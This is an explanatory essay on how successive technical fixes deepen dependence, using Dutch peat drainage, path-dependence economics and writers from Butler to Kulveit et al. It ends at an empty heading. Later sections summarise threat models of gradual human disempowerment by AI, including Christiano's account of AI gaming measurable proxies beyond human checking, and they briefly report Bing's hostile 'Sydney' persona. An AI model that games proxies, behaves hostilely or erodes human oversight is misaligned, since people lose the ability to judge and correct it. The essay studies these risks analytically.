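# How successive solutions can deepen dependence on automated systems that people cannot command

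## What a ratchet of dependence is

A ratchet of dependence is a sequence of technical solutions in which each solution increases the need for the next and makes it harder to go back. The name comes from a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. People who apply the idea to automation usually claim that societies use machines to meet shortages of energy, security, workers and income, then arrange daily life around the machines, and end up relying on systems they can no longer direct or switch off. Some parts of this claim can be true even if others are false.

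### Drained peat in the Netherlands

Peat is a soil made of dead plants, which hardly rot while they stay under water. It covers about 9% of the Netherlands, according to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Subsiding soils, rising costs* (2016). Farmers began to drain it around a thousand years ago because drained peat is very fertile. But peat shrinks as it dries, and once air gets in, it oxidises and part of it escapes as carbon dioxide. So the field sinks towards the lowered water and gets wet again, and somebody has to lower the water further. Dutch water managers call this last step "level indexation" and still practise it.

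The archaeologist and historian Sander van der Leeuw (2023), in *Land and Water, Land to Water, Water to Land*, traces the sequence in Rijnland, the district around Leiden. The first settlers dug short ditches around single houses and later raised the houses on mounds. The ditches grew longer as the ground sank. By about 900, neighbours were building dikes together. After sand closed the mouth of the Rhine, they dammed the river upstream and dug canals to carry off surface water. The canals could also let water in, so they then needed sluices. Eventually the fields lay lower than the waterways meant to drain them, and from 1408 mills driven by horses or wind lifted the water out.

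Meanwhile, the growing towns had little wood left to burn, so farmers dug up their peat and sold it as fuel, which turned fields into lakes. The largest lake, the Haarlemmermeer, reached the gates of Amsterdam in one storm of 1836 and the streets of Leiden in another. The state drained it with three steam pumping stations between 1848 and 1852.

*The relationship between ditch water level and peat subsidence* (Hessel, Bakema and colleagues, 2025) reports spring surveys of metal plates fixed at several depths in the peat at 29 sites, some of which were surveyed every year for about 50 years. The surface sank by an average of 0.7 centimetres a year, with a range from 0.07 to 1.8. A satellite study, *Peat subsidence and dynamics in Midden-Delfland, the Netherlands*, found a similar rate of 0.54 centimetres a year in one district. For earlier centuries, Hessel and colleagues cite estimates of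 0.13 to 0.20 centimetres a year until about 1850 and around 0.6 afterwards, when steam engines replaced windmills and could keep the ditches lower in winter. The better pumps made the ground sink at least three times as fast, which is the strongest sign in the Dutch record that a solution increased the need for more of the same solution.

These figures are less precise than they look. Van der Leeuw puts the sinking of intensively farmed Rijnland peat at about a metre per century, at least five times the older rate above, though that figure may describe the worst land. The plate readings vary a great deal from year to year because peat swells in a wet winter. The sinking has also slowed, from about 0.9 centimetres a year in the 1970s and 1980s to around 0.5 since, and Hessel and colleagues could not find one main cause. A ratchet does not have to speed up, and this one seems to have slowed.

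The total is less uncertain. In *Double trouble* (2016), Erkens, van der Meulen and Middelkoop calculate that a thousand years of cultivation lowered the Dutch coastal plain by 1.9 metres on average and left most of it below sea level. They attribute at least 66% of the lost volume to drainage and the rest to digging and burning.

Because of that loss, switching off the pumps would no longer return the land to its original state. A village that abandoned its ditches in the year 1000 would have got its marsh back, more or less. Large parts of the western Netherlands now lie between one and six metres below the sea. Flevolands Geheugen's *Subsidence in polders* explains that where the water outside always stands higher than the water inside, pumping is the only way to remove rain and seepage. Some of that water now passes four pumping stations before it reaches the sea, according to Flevolands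 Geheugen's *Water management and polders in the Netherlands Part I*. Without the pumps, the low ground would become a lake. In the eighteenth century, the people of Rijnland already wondered whether the land was still worth the expense, but deserting it would have caused major floods. When a system fails to return to its old state after the original cause has gone, scientists call this hysteresis, and some researchers use the same idea to model lost skills.

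Some measures can slow or stop the sinking, but none raises the land back up. Hessel and colleagues find that raising the ditch water by 10 centimetres is associated with 0.13 centimetres less sinking a year, a bit under a fifth of the average. PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency estimates that buried pipes which carry ditch water into the peat can halve the sinking on at least 40% of the peatland, with no loss of grass. Not lowering the water any further also halves the sinking, but yields fall. To stop it altogether, farmers have to give the land over to nature or to wetland crops such as cattail, and *Measures to reduce land subsidence and greenhouse gas emissions in peatlands* describes farming such crops as still in its start-up stage. Wetter peat also needs more water in dry summers, which STOWA's *Watervraag veenweidegebied* estimates at 30 to 40% more on average. All of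 this belongs to the exit cost, meaning everything people lose or pay in leaving a system, including the time they need to rebuild substitutes.

Staying, meanwhile, is cheap. The agency expects sinking peat to add about 200 million euros to the cost of rural water management over 40 years, or 5 million a year, and it doubts that this will much affect decisions about the land. Damage to roads and foundations costs far more, but the weight of the structures themselves causes much of it. People therefore have a reason to carry on, since staying adds a small yearly bill and leaving would bring a large, uncertain one.

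### The loop

The peat case follows a general sequence. People face a pressure, such as a shortage of farmland. They find a solution and adapt to it. The adaptation leaves them with a greater need than before, which requires another solution. Engineers call this a reinforcing feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction.

Adaptation is the easiest step to overlook. A windmill binds people only after they add the cattle, houses, taxes and debts that rely on it. In Rijnland, even public finance adapted. After the main dam broke in 1675, the towns lent the water authority money for repairs, and the authority then sold bonds against its future income from a tax on peat. It was therefore paying for flood protection with revenue from peat digging, which made floods worse.

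Nobody has to plan or even foresee such a sequence. When seventeenth-century engineers drained the English Fens, the peat wasted away until water would no longer run off by gravity. The same had happened to the Dutch centuries earlier, but *Draining the Peat Fens south of the Wash, England* argues that any memory of it had disappeared by then.

Loops can also include balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a response that limits it. The Dutch record has several examples. When wet fields yielded less grain and imported grain was cheap, farmers moved to grazing, which needs less drainage. When digging threatened the dams, the water authority restricted it. Under a rule published in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2026), a water board still lowers the ditch water by default as the ground sinks where fields lie at most 40 centimetres above the water in dry periods, but elsewhere it holds the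 level for a time. An advisory council, in a document also published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, wants to end this lowering altogether and admits that many farmers would then have to keep fewer animals or grow something else. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Landbouw, Visserij, Voedselzekerheid en Natuur* (2026) reopened a government subsidy for raising the groundwater in peat meadows.

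Almost any technology has some loop of this kind around it, so the word "ratchet" needs a test: whether the solution increased the need for the next one, whether people stood to lose more by leaving, and whether they became less able to direct or stop the system. The Dutch peatlands meet the first two conditions, but the case is much less bleak on the third.

### Dependence and command

Dependence here means the harm that people would suffer if a system stopped, given the substitutes they have. Command means the ability to direct, change or stop the system. Both definitions refer to a socio-technical system, meaning the machines together with the people, firms, rules and habits that make them work. Dependence can grow without any loss of command, although much writing about automation treats growing dependence as proof that command is shrinking.

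The Dutch depend heavily on their water defences, but they also command them. Dutch Water Sector counts more than 20,000 kilometres of dykes and storm-surge barriers and thousands of pumping stations, and quotes an official who credits them with "ensuring this country exists". When medieval Rijnland had to cooperate with its northern neighbour on a dam and a sluice, this led to a water authority that could overrule every other authority in its territory, including the highest, on matters of water. Water boards still set the water levels today. STOWA (2024), the boards' research foundation, lists permits and enforcement among their other instruments, and adds that provinces and municipalities can do much through spatial planning. As the Dutch came to depend more on their water defences, they built stronger institutions to control them.

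Automated sales calls are an example of the reverse, in which people lack command but are not dependent. The owner of a telephone cannot direct or stop the machines that dial it, but would lose nothing if the calls stopped.

The same distinction matters for artificial intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating tasks or decisions to machines does not amount to permanent human disempowerment. People may still have effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The paper sees the danger in whatever would make those safeguards stop working.

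Commanding a system takes the legal authority to give an order, the technical means to carry it out, and the ability to bear the consequences. A person or a government can have some of these and lack others. Many governments have the authority to ban sales calls and have done so, but they often lack the means to stop them, because callers can sit abroad and fake their numbers. A Dutch dairy farmer with a good pump has the means to lower the water in a ditch but no right to do so, since the water board decides the level. A railway company may own its track and have engineers who could re-lay it to a different width, but it could not bear the consequences, because its trains would no longer run onto the neighbouring lines.

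Dependence reduces people's command of a system when stopping it would do more harm than they could bear, even if the laws and machinery are in perfect order. The Dutch government could physically shut down every pumping station, but it never would, because the harm would be enormous. In a strict sense, then, the Dutch can still direct and change their system but have mostly lost the ability to stop it. How much that matters depends on what else people can do. A water board that can raise the water level, pay farmers to graze fewer cows or deliberately flood a particular polder still has plenty of command.

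It also matters whose command is meant. A household on its mound could once dig its own ditch. As threats grew, responsibility passed to villages, then to the regional water authority, then to the towns that financed it, and finally to the national state, which alone could pay for draining the Haarlemmermeer. Until 1986 a single official appointed by the government ruled the whole of Flevoland, a province on reclaimed land. Farmers lost command while the state gained it. "People can no longer control the system" might therefore be true of users and false of the firm that runs it, or true of every firm and false of a government. The claim is most demanding when it is about humanity as a whole, since it then requires that no firm, state or group of states could step in. Dutch water management comes near that limit in one respect, because no water board or government can set the height of the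 sea outside the dykes.

### Path dependence and Arthur's model

Economists have studied for decades how people get stuck with a technology. Their central concept is path dependence, which means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events. The usual example is the width of railway track, called its gauge. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, George Stephenson took the gauge of the first modern railways, 4 feet 8½ inches, from coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly preferred a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

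Puffert, following the economist Paul David, lists three conditions that together produce such an outcome. The parts of the system have to fit one another, as wheels have to fit rails. The technique has to offer increasing returns, meaning it becomes more attractive as more people use it. And the investment, whether in equipment or in trained people, has to be hard to reverse. Fit and increasing returns make it impractical to change a little at a time, while sunk investment makes it expensive to change all at once. The result is lock-in, where a choice persists because switching costs more than any single actor gains. Drained peatland meets all three conditions. Ditches, sluices and pumps have to match one another's levels, neighbours share the cost of a dike, and the investment includes ground that has since been lost as the peat oxidised.

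W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the part about increasing returns into a small mathematical model. Imagine a long line of buyers whose old equipment wears out at different times. When it does, the buyer has to take technology A or technology B, and keeps it from then on. Half of the buyers, the R-type, like A better to begin with, and the other half, the S-type, like B better. The value of a technology to a newcomer also depends on how many people already have it, written n_A and n_B:

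| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The letters a and b stand for what each technology is worth before anyone has adopted it, so a_R is larger than b_R and b_S is larger than a_S. The letters r and s stand for what each earlier adopter adds. Returns increase when r and s are positive, but they can also be negative, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites.

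Suppose an S-type buyer values B at 10 and A at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. This buyer chooses A when 8 + 0.1·n_A > 10 + 0.1·n_B, or n_A − n_B > 20. If 50 people have A and 31 have B, A is worth 13.0 and B is worth 13.1, so the buyer chooses B. If 50 have A and only 29 have B, B is worth 12.9, so the buyer chooses A despite preferring B before adopters are counted.

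From that moment both types buy only A, and every purchase widens its lead. Which technology reaches the threshold first is a matter of luck. Arthur assumed that an outside observer cannot know the order in which buyers arrive, so each arrival is like a coin toss that moves the lead up or down by one. In a long enough line, the lead is certain to cross the threshold on one side or the other. If R-types mirror the S-types in the example, each technology has an even chance, and the crossing takes 441 purchases on average, because a fair random walk needs an average of 21 × 21 steps to get 21 away from its start. With constant or diminishing returns, the two technologies instead end up with about half the market each, whatever the order of arrival.

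A subsidy for B has to come early or be large. At the start, slightly more than 2 would persuade any buyer to take B. Once A leads by 100, the government has to offer more than 8 to an S-type and more than 12 to an R-type, and the required subsidy rises with every sale. In the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an outcome.

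The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, all buyers value the technologies alike. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 4 but gains 0.3. Each buyer in turn sensibly chooses A. After 90 purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same 90 people had chosen it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply that somebody who foresaw this could sell B below cost at first and profit later. They sort path dependence into three degrees according to whether anyone could have known and done better. Their objection is fair where people foresee the outcome, but with a new technology they often don't.

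### What Arthur's model leaves out

Arthur kept the model simple on purpose and said so. In it, buyers consider only past adoptions, not future ones. Nobody owns either technology or can set its price. Most important here, nobody can decline to buy, because a buyer, he writes, "cannot afford to be without working machinery". Buyers cannot delay their purchases either.

In Arthur's model, people choose between technologies, and they need one of them from the beginning. A ratchet is partly about how that need arises. Adding a third option to Arthur's numbers, doing without, shows the difference. Suppose a drained farm is worth 10 to a family and an undrained marsh, with some fishing and a few sheep, is worth 9. Without drainage, the family would lose 1. Some centuries later the farm is still worth 10, but the ground has sunk, and without pumps it would be a lake worth 2. The family would now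 lose 8. Its dependence has grown eightfold because the alternative got worse, although the pumps serve it no better than the ditches once did. Arthur's increasing returns make the technology people use more appealing, whereas in the peatlands much of the growth in dependence came from the decline of the option people had given up.

Demand also differs, because each buyer in Arthur's account wants one machine, however many others have bought. In Rijnland, each time the land sank there was more water to pump out, and pumping it out let the land sink further. A society locked in to technology A in Arthur's sense could in principle switch to B if it spent enough, and would then need B just as much as it had needed A. The Dutch made that kind of switch when they replaced windmills with steam engines, but they then needed their pumps more than before.

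The model includes only buyers, who each decide for themselves and live with the combined result. It has no water board, owner or regulator who could command the system. Lock-in alone therefore doesn't show whether people have lost control of a system. The users of a locked-in technology may have a government that can change it, as Dutch farmers do, or they may have no one who can.

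## The view that dependence ends in loss of command

Many writers argue that heavy enough dependence on machines leads to loss of command, even if nobody intends it. Some made this argument long before computers existed. The Dutch have kept command of the pumps they depend on, but these writers doubt that people can do the same with machines in general.

### Butler and Ellul

In 1863, Samuel Butler wrote a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, which described machinery as a new kingdom of life that was evolving faster than plants or animals. Machines cannot breed by themselves, so people build each new generation, keeping the useful designs and dropping the rest. People also feed and repair the machines, and Butler saw more people every day spending their whole lives on this work. He expected the machines to become the masters and to treat people kindly,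 as people treat horses and dogs, and he thought people might even live better than before.

Butler's complaint was therefore about who would be in charge. He called on his readers to destroy every machine immediately. He wrote that if they thought this was impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

Butler applied an early but very strict test of whether people could give up their machines. He counted the lever as the ancestor of all machines, so by his standard people became slaves as soon as they couldn't do without a simple tool. People in 1863 could hardly have given up steam engines, but they could still decide where to lay a railway. Butler showed at most that they could no longer stop machinery as a whole.

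The French sociologist Jacques Ellul tried to explain in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954) why people would lose the ability to steer as well. By "technique" he meant roughly any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including office organisation and propaganda as well as machines. He described a process he called automatism. Once people have measured the results of two methods, he argued, they can no more choose between them than they can decide whether 4 is greater than 3. Anyone who prefers the less efficient method for personal or moral reasons has to compete with people who don't, and loses.

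He also thought that technique grows almost without anyone deciding that it should, which he called self-augmentation. His two laws of self-augmentation were that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and that it tends to grow geometrically because techniques combine with one another. Counting the possible combinations shows why he might have expected geometric growth. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. If combinations of any size count, each new technique roughly doubles the total. But most combinations are useless, so the total is a poor guide to how fast technology advances.

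Ellul argues that technique creates technical problems that only more technique can solve. His example is the kitchen unit that grinds up food waste and washes it down the sink. It makes housework easier, but the waste pollutes rivers that supply drinking water. Bacteria can break the waste down if they get enough oxygen, so engineers have to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers.

A town could also forbid the grinders. Ellul could reply that a well-run ban is, by his definition, itself a technique of administration, but then almost any response would confirm his theory. He also applied the law of irreversible progress only to technique as a whole, so a society that gave up several techniques would not refute it. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people will find it hard to keep a less efficient method where they compete and can measure the results. Researchers can check that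 claim industry by industry.

### Illich and Winner

Ellul was mainly concerned with how people choose a method. Ivan Illich, in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), was more interested in what happens to the alternative. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls a market. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for cases where people can meet a pressing need only with one type of product, and no longer by their own efforts. Los Angeles has become too spread out for walking, whether drivers buy Fords or Chevrolets. "Cars create distance," Illich wrote, and people then need cars to cover it, roughly as draining the Dutch marsh made people depend on further drainage.

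He also described how burial had changed in Mexico. A generation earlier, families had hired a gravedigger and a priest and done everything else themselves, including the wake and the dinner. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they struggled to find customers because people still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages with a coffin, a church service and embalming. By the time Illich was writing, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory.

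The two cases differ in how hard they would be to reverse. A legislature that makes undertakers compulsory can repeal the law, and families would probably relearn the undertakers' work in a few years, but repealing a law would not undo the layout of Los Angeles. Illich thought such a monopoly was hardest to leave once it was built into both the physical surroundings and people's habits, because by then their ability to act for themselves seems to have withered and they can no longer imagine a simple alternative.

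Individuals also have little reason to start giving up a system they depend on. Illich observed that far more people oppose cars than oppose driving them, because each driver considers the pollution from one car insignificant. He thought the public would end a radical monopoly only if it realised that paying once to end the monopoly was better than paying forever to maintain it. Reform could even delay this, because when consumers campaign for safer cars and wider roads and get them, they trust and rely on cars more.

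Illich underestimated how well some of these solutions would work. He wrote that the green revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, had failed and that feeding the hungry would make starvation worse by 1985. Since he wrote, the world's population has more than doubled, and the share of people who go hungry has fallen.

The political theorist Langdon Winner went further in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), arguing that technical systems change what people want. He called this reverse adaptation. In its introduction to an excerpt from the book, Mars Hill Audio explains the term as people adjusting their ends to match the available technical means. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had already noticed that "know-how" can become a goal in its own right.

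Winner's later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a tomato-picking machine developed by researchers at the University of California. The machine handled the fruit so roughly that breeders produced tougher tomatoes, which tasted worse. It was also so expensive that only large farms could afford it, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner's main point is that a machine can favour some people over others, but the example also illustrates reverse adaptation. Growers wanted a machine that could pick good tomatoes, but they came to judge tomatoes partly by whether they could withstand machine picking.

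For this reason Winner thought people should ask "What governs?" a technological society rather than "Who governs?", as The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes him. A government might have the legal authority, technical means and money to change a system but never do so, because its idea of success has come to match whatever the system produces. But people also change their idea of success for good reasons. Somebody could only tell the difference with a record of what people wanted before the system arrived.

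### Tainter and the cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter also described societies that become more burdened with each problem they solve, but he expected the process to end in collapse instead. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies usually solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and equipment. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) applies his idea to computers and stresses that complexity does help, but always requires energy and raw materials. A smartphone may need dozens of chemical elements, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine that can etch its most advanced chips.

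Tainter's central claim is that successive solutions bring diminishing returns. Suppose a kingdom hires officials a thousand at a time, and each thousand costs 4. The first thousand prevent losses worth 10, the second thousand 6 and the third thousand 3. The kingdom is 6 better off after the first round, 8 after the second and only 7 after the third. Its rulers may hire the third thousand anyway, because they feel threatened and taxpayers bear the cost. After enough rounds like this, the kingdom spends so much on officials that it has little left to deal with a bad harvest or an invasion.

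For Tainter, a society collapses when it quickly loses much of its complexity. Provinces break away, taxes go unpaid and people return to simpler arrangements, which can leave some of them better off. Collapse ends the ratchet, although nobody would choose to end it this way. It also differs from rule by machines, because Tainter's officials remain in command of their offices but can no longer afford them. If he is right about modern technology, the warning signs should be rising upkeep and shrinking gains. Ellul would instead expect the system to keep getting stronger while the people in it matter less.

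Girard and colleagues argue that complexity also causes ratchets, or changes that are hard to reverse. A person who wants to live without digital devices has to deal with employers, banks and public offices that are all organised around them. This makes it hard for one person to give up the devices, but it does not show that a whole society would find it equally hard.

### Joy and Christiano

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to a wide audience in the magazine *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, and reprinted a passage he had found in one of Kurzweil's books.

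According to this passage, machines could gain power over people without seizing it, even though people would never hand it over on purpose. People would let machines make more of their decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would become too complex for people to make. By then people could not turn the machines off, because they would depend on them so much that doing so would amount to suicide.

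The passage comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. Joy condemned the murders but thought the argument still deserved an answer. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, a hostile reply, Kilty (2000) names the manifesto as the source and attacks its premise that people will drift into dependence. Joy was more afraid of things that could copy themselves, such as engineered microbes. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether, so he still believed that people could stop.

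Kaczynski's passage assumes that the machines' decisions really are better. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose control because the decisions only look better. Developers train AI systems by trial and error, which works best when they can measure success. The number of crimes reported is easier to measure than the number committed, and whether a customer buys something is easier to measure than whether it does them any good. Christiano argued that as AI improves, society will get much better at reaching measurable goals, and the results will drift away from what people want.

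People will notice some of this at first and fix it, for instance by choosing a better measure or forbidding a trick. But the fixes also become complicated, until people need AI to design and check them, and they have to judge that AI by something they can measure too. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. His account is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, except that in Christiano's version people may still want what they always wanted but lose the ability to tell whether they are getting it.

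### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites Christiano for the claim that AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. Kulveit and colleagues then apply the idea of slow loss of control to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because none of them can run without human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. They think AI could remove this influence even if no AI system seeks power.

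People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so firms make those things. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, less of the money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster rival. Employers and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so those skills may decline before AI can do the work.

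Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. People may stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while having less and less say in what the economy does. Or they may become unable to pay for necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers could be doing well shortly before they lose most of their bargaining power.

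Labour's steady 60% share is also evidence against the ratchet, at least so far. A century of mechanisation did not reduce it, because machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but their argument about the economy depends on the prediction that AI will be different, since it may become able to do the new tasks as well.

Culture depends on people in another way, because a belief or custom survives only if people pass it on. One that ruins a community tends to disappear along with it, which puts a loose limit on how harmful a culture can become. AI systems that write, select and spread material could weaken this limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later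 models. Other companies' models could then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that Sydney did little harm, but the case suggests that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, although people did much of the spreading here.

States need their people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its people badly enough risks a revolt, and its police may refuse to put the revolt down. Automated forces would not refuse, and AI surveillance could find the organisers before a protest began. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law, and citizens can argue with them. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, the laws may become too complex for a citizen to understand without AI. Governments will still be tempted to automate, because they compete with other states and because software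 doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

The closest real example that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it lives on income such as oil revenue. Such states tend to be less responsive to their citizens, although Norway has stayed democratic despite having a great deal of oil. A rentier state still needs human police and officials, so it can illustrate only part of the paper's prediction.

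Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not correct a bad economy, or the reverse, because influence among the economy, culture and the state can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. The same temptation to replace people with AI also affects all three at once, so none is sure to stay healthy enough to correct the others.

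A solution can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their work or their taxes. They could respond by asking for more democratic control, but that would expose the state more to AI's effects on culture. This is the clearest ratchet in the paper, because the solution to lost wages creates a new dependence. The outcome isn't certain, though, since many pensioners already live on state payments and governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that pensioners' votes are safe only while the state still needs everyone else.

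### The argument as premises

These writers disagree about a lot, but most of their case for a ratchet of automation fits into five premises:

1. For each person, firm or government, handing the next task to a machine is better than keeping it. This is an empirical claim about cost, quality and competition. Firms that kept people in charge and did as well as their automated rivals for many years would refute it for their industry.

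2. Handing over tasks changes conditions so that people need to hand over more. This is also empirical. It would be false of a system if people adopted it, adapted to it and then needed no more of it than before, without anyone having to restrict it.

3. The ability to do without the machine decays. This is empirical and probably the easiest to test. It would be false if people who took over after years of automation did the job as well as before, or relearned it before the interruption did serious harm.

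4. Pressures in different parts of society reinforce one another. This is empirical but hard to test, because cheaper computing could speed up automation everywhere without one part pushing another. It would be false if automation in one area had no effect on the others, or usually led people to restrain it there.

5. The cost of leaving grows beyond what people are willing to pay. This is only partly empirical. Researchers can estimate the cost, but willingness depends on what people value, and a disaster can change it within weeks. A society that depended heavily on a system and chose to leave it would be a counterexample. To be fair, a defender of the premise would have to say in advance how much dependence counts as heavy.

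Even if all five are true, they show only that people will not stop the system, just as the Dutch will not stop their pumps. To conclude that people lose command, the argument must also assume that they become unable to direct or change the system while it runs. Ellul's reason for believing this is that competition leaves nothing to decide, Christiano's is that people can no longer judge the results, and Kulveit and colleagues' is that institutions stop responding to people they do not need. These are empirical claims too. The last has the least direct evidence because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet seen an economy, a culture or a state that could run without people.

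## The views that dependence can be corrected

Two groups of writers reject the argument that dependence ends in loss of command. One group thinks people usually notice a harmful dependence and deal with it by ordinary means, such as competition, regulation or protest. The other thinks people can change course, but only if they start early enough or have kept their systems easy to change.

### Three degrees of path dependence

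The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices can bind people for a long time. They doubt that this often leaves people worse off than they could have been. To explain why, they distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

1. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice binds people later but does no harm. Somebody who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it.

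2. In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly given what they know, and later learn that another choice would have been better. The outcome is "regrettable and costly to change", but nobody could have avoided it.

3. In third-degree path dependence, people know of a better option and have a workable way to get it, either at the time or later, and still end up with the worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome remediable.

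They argue that an outcome shows a market has failed only if it is remediable. Their example is home video recorders, where VHS drove out the rival Beta format even though many people believed Beta was better. If the two formats were equally good, the result was arbitrary but harmless. If Beta became better only later, buyers made a reasonable mistake. The market failed only if buyers could have known that Beta was better, or if everyone would now gain by switching together but nobody arranges it.

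Getting everyone to switch to a better technology also has a cost, which Liebowitz and Margolis treat like any other. Suppose every owner would gain 15 from having Beta instead of VHS, and a new recorder and tapes cost 10, leaving a gain of 5 before the cost of coordinating the switch. Nobody wants to switch alone, because friends and rental shops use VHS, so somebody has to persuade all the owners to switch at once. If that costs another 8 per owner, the total cost is 18, which is more than the gain of 15, so by their definition there is no failure to remedy.

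They expect remediable lock-in to be rare because anyone who sees a large gain has a reason to pursue it. They also dispute the usual story about Beta. Sony began selling Beta recorders more than a year before VHS appeared, but VHS tapes could hold a whole film, and buyers abandoned Beta despite its early lead.

This weakens the ratchet argument less than it might seem to. Medieval Dutch farmers could hardly have known what drainage would do to their peat over centuries, so their mistake was of the second degree, and today the pumps are worth far more than they cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would find nothing to remedy there, but the Dutch still cannot stop pumping. Under their definition, the more it costs to leave a system, the less likely staying is to count as a failure, so a perfect ratchet, oddly, would not count as one at all. They are asking whether people have wasted wealth, not whether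 people can still direct or stop what they depend on.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known dispute over remediable lock-in is about the typewriter keyboard. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David argued that the standard QWERTY layout is much worse than the one August Dvorak patented in 1936. He thought typists were stuck with QWERTY because few would learn Dvorak while Dvorak machines were rare, and the machines would stay rare while few typists knew the layout. He repeated a claim that typists who retrained would earn back the cost within ten days of starting. If that was right, people had spent decades using a worse layout when they could have corrected the mistake.

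*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. The keyboard's best results came from a wartime US Navy trial, and Liebowitz and Margolis found signs that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, had run it. In a 1956 government test, typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than typists who spent the same time practising on QWERTY.

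The economist Deirdre McCloskey also asked why, if another keyboard is so much better, an insurance company with 3,000 typists hasn't found it profitable to switch. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replies that this test is circular because it assumes that markets correct every mistake worth correcting, which is the point in dispute. What is profitable for one firm may also differ from what would benefit everyone.

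A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose retraining takes a typist 25 working days and makes her 5% faster. She gains one day for every 20 she works, so she makes up the lost time after 500 working days, or about two years. A company whose typists leave after one year would lose money on the training, so it is right to refuse. But over a career of 5,000 working days, the typist would gain 250 days for the 25 she spent, so typists as a group miss out when companies refuse.

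The typist could pay for the training herself. Anyone can now switch a computer to the Dvorak layout for free in its settings, so a shortage of machines is no longer an obstacle, yet very few people switch. That is hard to explain if the benefit is large. QWERTY therefore seems to be a poor example of a costly mistake, though it may still be a good example of a small early event with a lasting effect.

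David also objects that sceptics place the burden of proof on him. They ask him to show that the losses from lock-in are large but have not shown that they are small, and either claim requires modelling a world that never existed. He had cited the "millennium bug", a fault in old software that stored years as two digits, which he expected to cost about $300 billion to repair. McCloskey thought this was small compared with the world economy, but David pointed out that it roughly equalled a decade of foreign direct investment in emerging markets. The bug is evidence both for and against the ratchet argument, because people could correct an old choice but had to pay an enormous amount to do so.

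David concedes to the sceptics that most arrangements are less stable than keyboards and railway gauges, because political, cultural and environmental events keep disturbing them. He considers those two examples useful partly because they settled so long ago and are still around. Like Arthur's model, the whole dispute concerns which version of a tool people use, so it is of little help with cases like the peatlands.

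### AI as a normal technology

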